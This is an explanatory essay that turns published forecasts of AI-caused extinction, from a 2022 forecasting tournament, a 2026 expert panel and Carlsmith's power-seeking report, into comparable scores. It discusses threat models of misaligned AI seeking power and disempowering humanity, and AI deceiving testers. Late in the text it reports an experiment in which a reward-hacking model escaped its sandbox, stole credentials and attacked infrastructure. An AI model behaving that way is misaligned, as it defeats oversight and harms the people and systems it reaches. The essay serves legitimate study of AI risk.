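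The two groups still disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and it was more willing to rely on arguments with several steps.

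Rosenberg and colleagues' definition of catastrophe probably also lowered the forecasts. A commenter on the institute's summary estimated that the definition covered only a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI, because he thought AI systems that took power would often leave some people alive. His estimate would mean multiplying the probability by four, which adds 1.2 points to the score. The institute replied that it had wanted a broader definition but could not find a satisfactory test for outcomes such as a permanent dystopia.

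### Whose judgement to trust

The case for the superforecasters rests on their record, which comes from short-term questions. In a six-year online competition that compared them with other forecasters, the average question stayed open for 214 days. A forecast made in 2022 about 2100 covers a period more than 100 times as long. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a forum post that covers several such forecasts, cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting.

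Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts, and within both groups, people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. If good judges of other people's opinions are also good judges of the future, the right score for scale is closer to 12 or 13 than to 15. But the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting each other, which is easier for members of a small community who have discussed forecasts for years. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

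The link between high scores and low probabilities may also be an artefact. People tend to assume that others think as they do, and the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how worried everyone else was. Someone with an unusually high estimate would therefore lose points for misjudging other people's views, whether or not their own estimate was correct.

A common objection is that the superforecasters had not understood the arguments. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the case for AI extinction before, and that a couple of months was too short to absorb it alongside a dozen other questions. The follow-up partly answers this objection. Its sceptics spent 80 hours on the subject, questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere, and could summarise their opponents' views well, yet their median rose only from 0.10%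 to 0.12%.

Commenters under the institute's summary argued at length about how much that should worry the other side. One superforecaster argued that when a complicated argument fails to persuade intelligent people with no particular reason to be biased, its supporters should doubt it. A critic replied that the institute had chosen these people because they were sceptical, and that several members of the concerned group had forecasting records at least as good as the superforecasters'. The superforecaster conceded the point about selection but noted that the original tournament had not picked superforecasters for their scepticism, and the experts had failed to persuade them there too. That reply is sound, although the groups debated much less thoroughly in 2022 than in 2023.

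Another commenter thought the sceptics had the easier side to argue. Nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened, so a sceptic can point to history, while a worried person has to explain step by step why the future will differ. On this view, the worried position requires long arguments, so we can infer little from them about the people who hold it. The superforecaster agreed that this explained the long arguments but still distrusted them, because long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong, however good the reason for making them.

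Experts know more about how AI systems work and what might go wrong with them, but their estimates may be skewed by who chooses to enter the field. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of experts and 11% of superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk. These percentages cover experts on every subject, so the AI specialists may have differed. In addition, 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the topic.

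Yet the AI experts' 3% is not high for AI researchers. AI Impacts' surveys of a much broader group found a median of 5% in 2022 and 2023, though for a broader event that included disempowerment. If selection inflated the tournament's estimate, it did so less than one might expect when so many of the sample came from one movement. The superforecasters are the outliers among the groups with published medians, and they also have the least to gain personally from a high or low number.

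### The Mathematical Olympiad and other questions with answers

By mid-2025, time had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute published the results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of them concerned what AI systems could do, and on all four the experts came closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

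| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Top score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Top score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the Olympiad surprised them most. Superforecasters had expected an AI to win gold in 2035 and experts in 2030.

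Suppose someone in 2022 believed that one of the two groups was right about extinction, and that each was equally likely to be. The average of 3% and 0.38% is 1.7%, which scores 14.5. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so this person should now think there is about a 79% chance that the experts are right. The weighted average rises to 2.4%, which scores 14.8. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes would raise the score only to 14.9, even though this counts the same surprise, faster progress than expected, four times. Evidence of this kind could not raise the score above 15.0, the score for the experts' estimate.

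That calculation assumes that a group better at forecasting test scores is also better at forecasting extinction, and the tournament gives little support for this. Across participants, accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so the results don't show that better forecasters were either more or less worried. A modest link might have gone undetected, because there were only 38 settled questions and many were about unlikely events that did not happen.

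Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Experts did worse on some questions about climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The climate experts were mostly different people from the AI experts, but the pattern suggests that specialists may expect rapid progress in whatever they study, which happened to be right for AI between 2022 and 2025.

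The Olympiad result bears more directly on extinction through the superforecasters' conditional forecast that general AI by 2070 would raise the risk to about 1%. A superforecaster who now expects general AI well before then should move towards 1%, or somewhat higher if an earlier arrival leaves more of the century for things to go wrong. A probability of 1% scores 14. On their reasoning, surprising progress in mathematics makes AI risk several times more important than their 2022 answers implied, but it doesn't support an estimate of 20%. In 2022 they gave only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would agree by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, compared with the experts' 9%. The outcome will show whether they underestimated progress on something closer to the danger itself, as they did with test scores.

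### The scores

| Median forecast for 2100 | Probability | Uncapped score |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, extinction | 3% | 15.0 |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.38% | 13.2 |
| AI experts, global catastrophe | 12% | 16.2 |
| Superforecasters, global catastrophe | 2.13% | 14.7 |

Using the catastrophe figures adds 1.2 points for the experts and 1.5 for the superforecasters, but it treats the death of a tenth of humanity as if it were extinction.

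All four scores are based on medians, and means would probably be higher. The sceptics in the follow-up, most of them superforecasters, ended with a mean almost four times their median. If the tournament superforecasters' answers were spread in the same way, their mean for extinction would have been about 1.5%, which would give a score of 14.3.

The published medians give extinction scores of 15.0 for the experts and 13.2 for the superforecasters. Someone who adopts the experts' estimate will value work on AI risk about eight times as highly as someone who adopts the superforecasters', even if they agree about everything else.

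## The 2026 expert panel: which event, by when, and on what assumption about AI progress

The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In June 2025 the same institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions about AI every month. The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about catastrophe. None of the answers can be used in the scale formula without adjustment, because some assume a particular pace of AI progress, all describe a disaster that most people could survive, and all cover only the period up to a fixed date.

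### The panel and its questions

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a panel of 339 experts: highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. The institute looked for people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, whether or not they worked on existential risk. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and their forecasts of AI progress were similar across professions. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

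The main question in the ninth wave was about AI directly causing a global catastrophe, which by the institute's usual threshold of 10% of humanity means over 800 million deaths within five years. According to Insider.gr, a Greek site that carries a Bloomberg article on the survey, participants also had in mind engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons and AI escalating a nuclear conflict, so the catastrophe need not involve an AI that escapes human control.

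The panel gave some of its forecasts on the assumption that one of three scenarios comes true by the end of 2030. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used the same scenarios and summarise them as follows:

- With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student, handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
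- With moderate progress, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- With rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It turns years of research into months or days, writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, and can control robots in any home or factory.

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not anyone uses it for that.

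The first two rows below come from the Forecasting Research Institute and the last two from Insider.gr. All are medians.

| AI-caused global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, assuming slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, assuming rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Experts, no scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, no scenario assumed | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

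Rapid progress roughly doubled the superforecasters' probabilities too, which would put them near 5% by 2100.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster AI progress adds to the danger because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules first. These forecasters were evidently allowing for future efforts to prevent a catastrophe.

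The superforecasters' figure for 2100 is almost the same as in the 2022 tournament, when it was 2.13%. Their figure for 2030 is ten times what it was then, although only a little over half of the time between the tournament and 2030 remains. The experts' 5% is much lower than the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022, but these are different experts, so the drop is poor evidence that anyone has become less worried.

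### From a scenario to an overall probability

Someone who is sure that AI will progress rapidly can take 10% as the probability by 2100. Anyone less certain has to weight each scenario's probability by the chance of that scenario. With only two scenarios, rapid (R) and slow (S), the probability of a catastrophe C is

P(C) = P(C given R) × P(R) + P(C given S) × P(S).

If rapid progress has a 25% chance and slow progress 75%, the overall probability is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%, which scores 15.2. Each extra ten percentage points of weight on rapid progress adds 0.8 percentage points to the overall probability. Under any weighting, the probability stays between 2% and 10%, and the score between 14.6 and 16.

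The 25% weight is close to the 23% that the average expert answered for rapid progress in the panel's first wave, in mid-2025. The average answer for slow progress was 28%, leaving 49% for moderate. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement, presented the 23% as the chance of rapid progress. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the forum writer titotal objected that the question had instead asked what percentage of panel members would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030.

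These two numbers can be far apart. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has probability p, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p). If that comes to 23%, p is only about 4%. The institute corrected its wording after the criticism. It defended the question by saying that it can check a forecast of the panel's vote, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. At least one superforecaster admitted to mistakenly answering the simpler question of how likely rapid progress is. Nobody knows how many others did the same, so the 23% combines the two kinds of answer in unknown proportions.

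The confusion matters less for a scale score than for a forecast of AI progress. Using 4% instead of 23% as the weight on rapid progress lowers the probability of catastrophe from 3.8% to 2.3% and reduces the score by 0.4.

There are reasons to put either more or less weight on rapid progress. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked other groups a similar question between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, superforecasters gave rapid progress a weight of 12.6%, economists 14.0% and the public 18.1%. Those weights give probabilities of catastrophe between 3.0% and 3.4%.

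*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's eighth wave, from April and May 2026. One question asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time it takes a human expert. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. Experts and superforecasters also expected AI to have a larger impact on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. These results suggest that a mid-2025 weight on the rapid scenario is now too low, though that scenario also requires robots that can work in any home, and success at programming is little evidence of progress on those.

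Even with the right weight, the calculation is rough, because it combines an average weight with two medians. Take three invented panel members:

| Person | Chance of rapid progress | Catastrophe if rapid | Catastrophe if slow | Own overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 30% | 10% | 15% |
| B | 60% | 10% | 1% | 6.4% |
| C | 10% | 5% | 2% | 2.3% |
| Median | 25% | 10% | 2% | 6.4% |

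The three inputs have the same medians as in the calculation above, which combine to 4%. But nobody in the group puts the overall probability at 4%, and the median of their overall probabilities is 6.4%.

The calculation comes surprisingly close to the answers experts gave with no scenario assumed. With a weight of 25%, it gives 0.31% by 2030, 2.0% by 2050 and 4.0% by 2100, compared with the experts' 0.3%, 2% and 5%. Some of this agreement must be luck, because the calculation treats the moderate scenario as if it were the slow one. With the first wave's weights for all three scenarios, the total for 2100 would be 5% if the risk under moderate progress were about 4.4%, a believable figure between 2% and 10%.

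If a panel has directly given an overall probability, that number is better for the formula. The calculation is useful for readers who disagree with the panel about how fast AI will progress but trust its judgement of what would follow.

The gap between 2% and 10% is also not an estimate of how much slowing AI down would reduce the risk. The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, so the slow one still leaves 70 years in which dangerous systems could appear. And, as Karger, Kuusela and colleagues point out about their economic forecasts, worlds with rapid AI progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways. For example, if progress is more likely to be rapid when governments are racing each other, part of the extra risk comes from the race, and technical obstacles that slowed AI down would not necessarily remove that part.

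### From a tenth of humanity to everyone

The word "catastrophe" covers events of very different sizes. The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Superforecasters considered an event of this size more likely than experts did, but a global catastrophe less than half as likely, so their low estimates for catastrophe don't come from a belief that AI is harmless.

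A separate panel used a threshold between those two. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts judged 24 types of AI risk. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, and gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing one by 2030. Putting the 62% for a serious accident into the formula would give a score of 17.6, compared with 14.6 for a global catastrophe by the same date. The three-point difference comes entirely from treating an event that might kill 50 people as though it killed everyone.

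Using the figures for global catastrophe makes the same mistake on a smaller scale. To turn them into probabilities of extinction, one multiplies by the share of such catastrophes that would leave no survivors:

P(extinction) = P(global catastrophe) × P(extinction given global catastrophe).

The ninth wave's headline results don't include that share, but the 2022 tournament asked about both events. The AI experts' median forecasts were 3% for extinction by 2100 and 12% for global catastrophe, a share of 25%. The superforecasters' medians were 0.38% and 2.13%, a share of about 18%. Applying these shares to the 2026 panel reduces the experts' 5% to 1.25% and the superforecasters' 2.4% to 0.43%, which lowers the experts' score by 1.2 and the superforecasters' by 1.5.

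These shares are only illustrations, because dividing one median by another has the same defect as multiplying them. The share also depends on the date. The superforecasters' medians imply that only about 4% of AI catastrophes by 2050 would be extinctions, perhaps because they thought AI would need longer to become capable of reaching every survivor. The 2026 experts may also have different disasters in mind from the 2022 experts. A pandemic that terrorists start with AI's help could easily kill a tenth of humanity but is very unlikely to kill everyone, whereas an AI that sets out to eliminate people might kill more than a tenth.

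In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a much higher figure, a 65% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would reduce the population by 95% or more. For a biological catastrophe they said 8%. A 95% reduction would leave about 400 million people alive, so the share of AI catastrophes that cause extinction should be lower than 65%. With 65% as an upper limit, the expert panel's 5% would become at most 3.3%, for a score of 15.0. The conversion therefore lowers the experts' score by between 0.4 of a point and a little over one point, depending on whose share one uses. The reduction is larger for anyone who expects human attackers to cause most AI disasters.

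The question left out a permanent loss of control in which few people die, and multiplying the panel's answers can't correct for that. A reader who considers such an outcome as bad as extinction has to add its probability separately. Someone who accepts the experts' 1.25% for extinction and puts a further 2% on disempowerment with few deaths would use 3.25%, which scores 15.0. The 2% is invented for this example, and the panel's answers can't be used to check it. For readers who think an AI takeover would probably kill few people, the probability they add could be larger than the total the panel estimated.

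The panel's 5% matches the median that AI researchers gave AI Impacts in 2023, but the researchers were estimating extinction or permanent disempowerment, while the panel was estimating a disaster that most of humanity would probably survive. If both groups meant their answers literally, the researchers were considerably more worried about extinction and disempowerment than the panel was, unless the panel gives several per cent to a bloodless takeover.

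### From one deadline to another

A third conversion puts estimates with different deadlines on the same timescale. Insider.gr reports that the head of a safety research team at Anthropic publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Comparing this with forecasts for 2100 requires an assumption about the risk after the first ten years.

The simplest assumption is that every decade carries the same 10% risk for those who have survived so far. The probability of surviving one decade is then 0.9, and of surviving two it is 0.9 × 0.9. From the end of 2026 to the end of 2100 there are 74 years, or 7.4 decades, so the probability of a catastrophe is

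1 − 0.9^7.4 = 54%.

(Adding 10% per decade would give 74%, which is too high because humanity can only die out once.) The uncapped score rises from 16 to 17.5.

A constant rate suits dangers such as asteroid impacts, whose causes stay much the same from one century to the next, but the danger from AI depends on AI's capabilities, which change quickly. In the panel's eighth wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined this as affordable AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Assuming it does arrive, the median expert gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Someone who thinks that only such systems could end humanity should expect little risk before they exist and a great deal when they first appear.

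The risk after that is less clear. If people learn to control the first very powerful systems, they may be able to use those systems to guard against later ones, and the risk could fall almost to zero. If control depends on continual effort, or if every new generation of AI brings new problems, the risk could persist or grow.

Uncertainty about which of these worlds we live in is also a reason for the rate to fall over time. Suppose AI is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 20% risk of extinction per decade. The risk in the first decade is then 10%. If humanity survives that decade, the probability that AI is harmless rises to 56%, so the risk in the second decade is 8.9%. The total risk by 2100 is 40%, compared with 54% if the risk stayed at 10% per decade. In an extreme version, with a 10% chance that the first powerful systems kill everyone within ten years and no danger otherwise,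 the total by 2100 is still 10%. An estimate of 10% for the next decade could therefore mean anything from 10% to well over 54% by the end of the century.

The panel gave forecasts for several dates, so its later forecasts can be compared with what a constant yearly rate would predict. The third column below assumes that the yearly rate of risk from mid-2026 to the end of 2030 continues until the end of 2100.

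| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2100 at a constant rate | By 2100, the panel's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1.3% | 2% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 15.3% | 10% |
| Experts, no scenario | 0.3% | 4.9% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, no scenario | 0.1% | 1.6% | 2.4% |

Assuming a constant rate gives too low a total if progress is slow, because more of the danger comes late in the century, and too high a total if progress is rapid, because more of it comes early. When experts assumed no scenario, these errors nearly cancel, so a constant rate seems almost exactly right even though few of them may believe the rate is constant.

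The largest error in the table is a factor of about 1.5, or 0.4 of a point. That is tolerable for this panel, whose probabilities are low and change slowly. The error is much larger for people who expect a catastrophe soon or not at all, so it is better to ask them directly about 2100 than to extrapolate.

### The scores

The last two columns convert the panel's forecasts for 2100 into probabilities of extinction using the 2022 tournament's shares, which were 25% for experts and 18% for superforecasters.

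| Forecast for 2100 | Global catastrophe (score) | Extinction, illustrative | Uncapped score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 2% (14.6) | 0.5% | 13.4 |
| Experts, no scenario | 5% (15.4) | 1.25% | 14.2 |
| Experts, rapid progress | 10% (16) | 2.5% | 14.8 |
| Superforecasters, no scenario | 2.4% (14.8) | 0.43% | 13.3 |

The third row from the bottom is the natural starting point for a reader with no firm view on the speed of AI progress. It gives a score of 14.2 for extinction alone, and adding a probability of disempowerment raises the score. Disagreeing with the experts about progress can raise the 14.2 by at most 0.6 or lower it by at most 0.8.

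## Joseph Carlsmith's step-by-step estimate and researchers' public numbers

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, splits one route to catastrophe into six premises, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get about 5% by 2070. Readers who disagree with any of the six numbers can substitute their own and work out a new total, whereas readers who disagree with a panel's median can only replace the whole number. Most of the famous public estimates also come without a breakdown.

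### Six premises

Carlsmith worries about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. He counts such a system as misaligned if flaws in its objectives would lead it to seek power in ways nobody intended.

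Each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true, which is why he can multiply them.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
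| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for feasibility is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which he does not defend in the report. The 2026 expert panel's medians for artificial general intelligence, a somewhat different threshold, imply a similar figure of 60% by 2065. On incentives, Carlsmith expects planning and strategic awareness to help with many useful tasks, but he gives a 20% chance that collections of narrow, specialised systems will do them instead.

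He found alignment harder to judge. Current methods search for systems that perform well on some measure but don't directly control their goals, so a perfectly aligned system would be very hard to build. But a system needs to behave well only in the situations it will face, and training strongly against any visible power-seeking might help a lot. He also expects ordinary testing to catch many problems unless a system successfully pretends to be safer than it is.

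If misaligned systems are easier to build than aligned ones and still tempting to use, Carlsmith expects less cautious organisations to use them and others to follow for fear of falling behind. He gives a 35% chance of avoiding a trillion dollars of damage (about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina), partly because smaller accidents might prompt people to act in time. He thinks the world might still respond effectively even after damage on that scale, so he puts the chance of complete disempowerment at only 40%. He admits he has not thought much about the final premise.

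These numbers already allow for accidents, regulation and self-interest, so the 5% is an unconditional estimate. The event it describes fits the scale formula without the conversion that the panel's global catastrophe needed, giving a score of 15.4. But the estimate covers only one kind of disaster before one date. Carlsmith leaves out people using AI to gain power for themselves and misaligned systems that cause a catastrophe without seeking power. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the six premises, and more for later dates.

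A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* warned that a narrow definition can lower an estimate just by moving some dangers into another category. The effect on the score may be small. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, put 30% on Carlsmith's scenario and 35–40% on any existential catastrophe caused by AI, which changes the score by at most a quarter of a point.

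In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his total to more than 10%, for a score above 16. The note gives no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones changed. Moderate increases in the first five, from 65%, 80%, 40%, 65% and 40% to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, would be enough to reach 10%.

### How the total responds to each premise

Doubling or halving the probability of any premise doubles or halves the total, but some premises have more room to rise than others. Raising the probability of either alignment difficulty or disempowerment to 100% would multiply the total by 2.5 and add 0.8 to the score, while raising the final premise to 100% would add almost nothing. Lowering any of the six probabilities toward zero would lower the score without limit.

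| Change to Carlsmith's figures | Total | Uncapped score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 15.4 |
| Feasibility 90% instead of 65% | 7.1% | 15.7 |
| Alignment difficulty 80% instead of 40% | 10.3% | 16.0 |
| Alignment difficulty and disempowerment both 80% | 20.6% | 16.6 |
| First five premises all 10 percentage points higher | 12.0% | 16.2 |
| First five premises all 10 percentage points lower | 1.8% | 14.5 |
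| Disempowerment 5% instead of 40% | 0.6% | 13.6 |

Few people could defend any of these guesses to within ten percentage points, but lowering each of the first five by ten points gives a total of 1.8%, and raising each by ten gives 12%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%, which correspond to scale scores of 14 and 17.2. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations were fresh in his mind.

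### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked people with a wide range of views to review the report, and twelve allowed it to publish their probabilities. In its *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy asked only for rough numbers for loosely defined claims, so the exact size of a very small answer means little.

| Reviewer | Feasible | Incentives | Alignment hard | $1 trillion damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall | Score |
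|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | – | – | – | – | – | over 77% | 17.8 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% | 17.6 |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 17.0 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% | 16.2 |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 15.9 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 15.1 |
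| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% | 14.6 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% | 14.6 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 13.4 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 13.2 |
| Anonymous academic | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% | below 8 |
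| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 4.6 |

Soares used three premises of his own instead of Carlsmith's six. The anonymous academic may have misread the final premise. The mean of the twelve totals is about 17% and the median a little under 3%, but Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask, so neither average represents a wider group.

Kokotajlo and Garfinkel answered every question. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44% and Garfinkel's to 0.4%, about four points apart. Alignment difficulty accounts for 1.4 of those points, disempowerment for 1.0 and feasibility for 0.8. Garfinkel thought that selecting for systems that don't seek power might be easy in practice. Kokotajlo gave even odds that APS systems would be feasible by 2030. He objected that much of the case for optimism relies on early accidents serving as warnings, and he saw many ways the world might not get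 suitable ones.

Opposite beliefs can also produce the same total. Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both arrived at 2%, but Wallace thought APS systems were unlikely by 2070 and dangerous if they came, while the engineer thought they would very likely come but were unlikely to do a trillion dollars of damage. If somebody built such systems tomorrow, Wallace's remaining figures would give a 17% chance of catastrophe and the engineer's 2.5%. Two people who agree on the scale score today could then differ by 1.7 points.

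### Thorstad's one in five million

Most of the difference between Carlsmith's estimate and the philosopher David Thorstad's comes from two premises. Thorstad gave alignment difficulty a probability of 0.1% and disempowerment 0.5%, while Carlsmith gave each 40%. Using Carlsmith's figures for these two premises and Thorstad's for the rest would give a total of 0.7% and a score of 13.7.

In his review, Thorstad called for a more positive argument that capable AI systems would seek power, and doubted that humanity's disempowerment would be permanent. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) later set out the first objection in full. Thorstad argues that even if power would help an agent achieve most goals, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power, let alone so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity. The case for catastrophe, he argues, needs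 this last, much stronger claim. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

He accepts that training can produce unintended goals. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys hoarded keys and ignored the chests. But many such examples involve very simple systems, and he thinks language models understand human instructions and morality too well to make similar mistakes on a catastrophic scale. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked if it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

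Thorstad also examines a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their model, shutdown is a state that an agent can never leave. They consider every way to rearrange the values an agent assigns to the possible outcomes. Under most of these arrangements, the agent does better by keeping its options open, so it avoids shutdown.

Thorstad replies by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent inside it can move around for ever, counting sheep for example, but can't leave. By the same theorem, most agents would now choose Dreamland, so designers would have an easy way to make them safe. Someone might object that an intelligent agent would see all those states as equivalent. But then we can no longer predict much about what the agent will do from the number of available states, and the original argument loses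 its force too.

These are good reasons to lower the probability of alignment difficulty, but they don't support a figure as low as 0.1%. A claim can be true even if the leading arguments for it fail, and Thorstad's 2026 paper offers no probability of its own. GPT-4o's answer is also weak evidence, because a model can answer a hypothetical question correctly and still act badly. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* describes an Anthropic experiment with a model trained in an environment where it could exploit flaws in its reward system. In a simulated test, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure while trying to complete its task. This weakens the inference from good answers to good behaviour, although nothing in the experiment resembles a plan to disempower humanity.

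A reader who finds Thorstad mostly convincing might cut the probability for alignment difficulty from 40% to 10%, which gives a total of 1.3% and a score of 14.2. To reach a score of 4.6, the reader would have to be almost certain both that aligned systems won't be much harder to build and that, if they are, people would still keep or regain control.

In the comments on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, one reader called Thorstad's total laughable. Another replied that very low probabilities are fine in principle, since anyone who divides 100% among millions of possibilities must give most of them a tiny probability. Someone also suggested being more hesitant about very low numbers in a chain than about very high ones, which is sensible because one very low number changes the product far more than one very high number does.

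### Superforecasters on the same premises

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked a group of superforecasters how likely Carlsmith's premises were, and 21 of them reviewed his report. They first answered alone, then challenged each other on a shared platform, and last updated their forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith gives the final medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

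| Premise | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment hard | 40% | 20.8% | 58% | 41.8% |
| $1 trillion damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people would build APS systems and struggle to align them, so halfway down the table their running product is twice his. The running products are still close after the step for a trillion dollars of damage. Nearly all of the disagreement is about whether people could stop a serious failure from growing into a permanent loss of control, and whether such a loss would be a catastrophe.

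Carlsmith regards that last question as largely one of ethics, where forecasting skill gives no special authority. Anyone using the superforecasters' numbers in the scale formula can therefore substitute their own answer. The superforecasters' direct estimate for the whole argument was 1%, which scores 14. Replacing their 40% for the final premise with Carlsmith's 95% would raise it to about 2.4%, which scores 14.8.

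Their answers about a longer period were also higher. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control systems by 2200. Multiplying those figures gives 2.4%, which excludes any risk from general intelligence that arrives after 2070.

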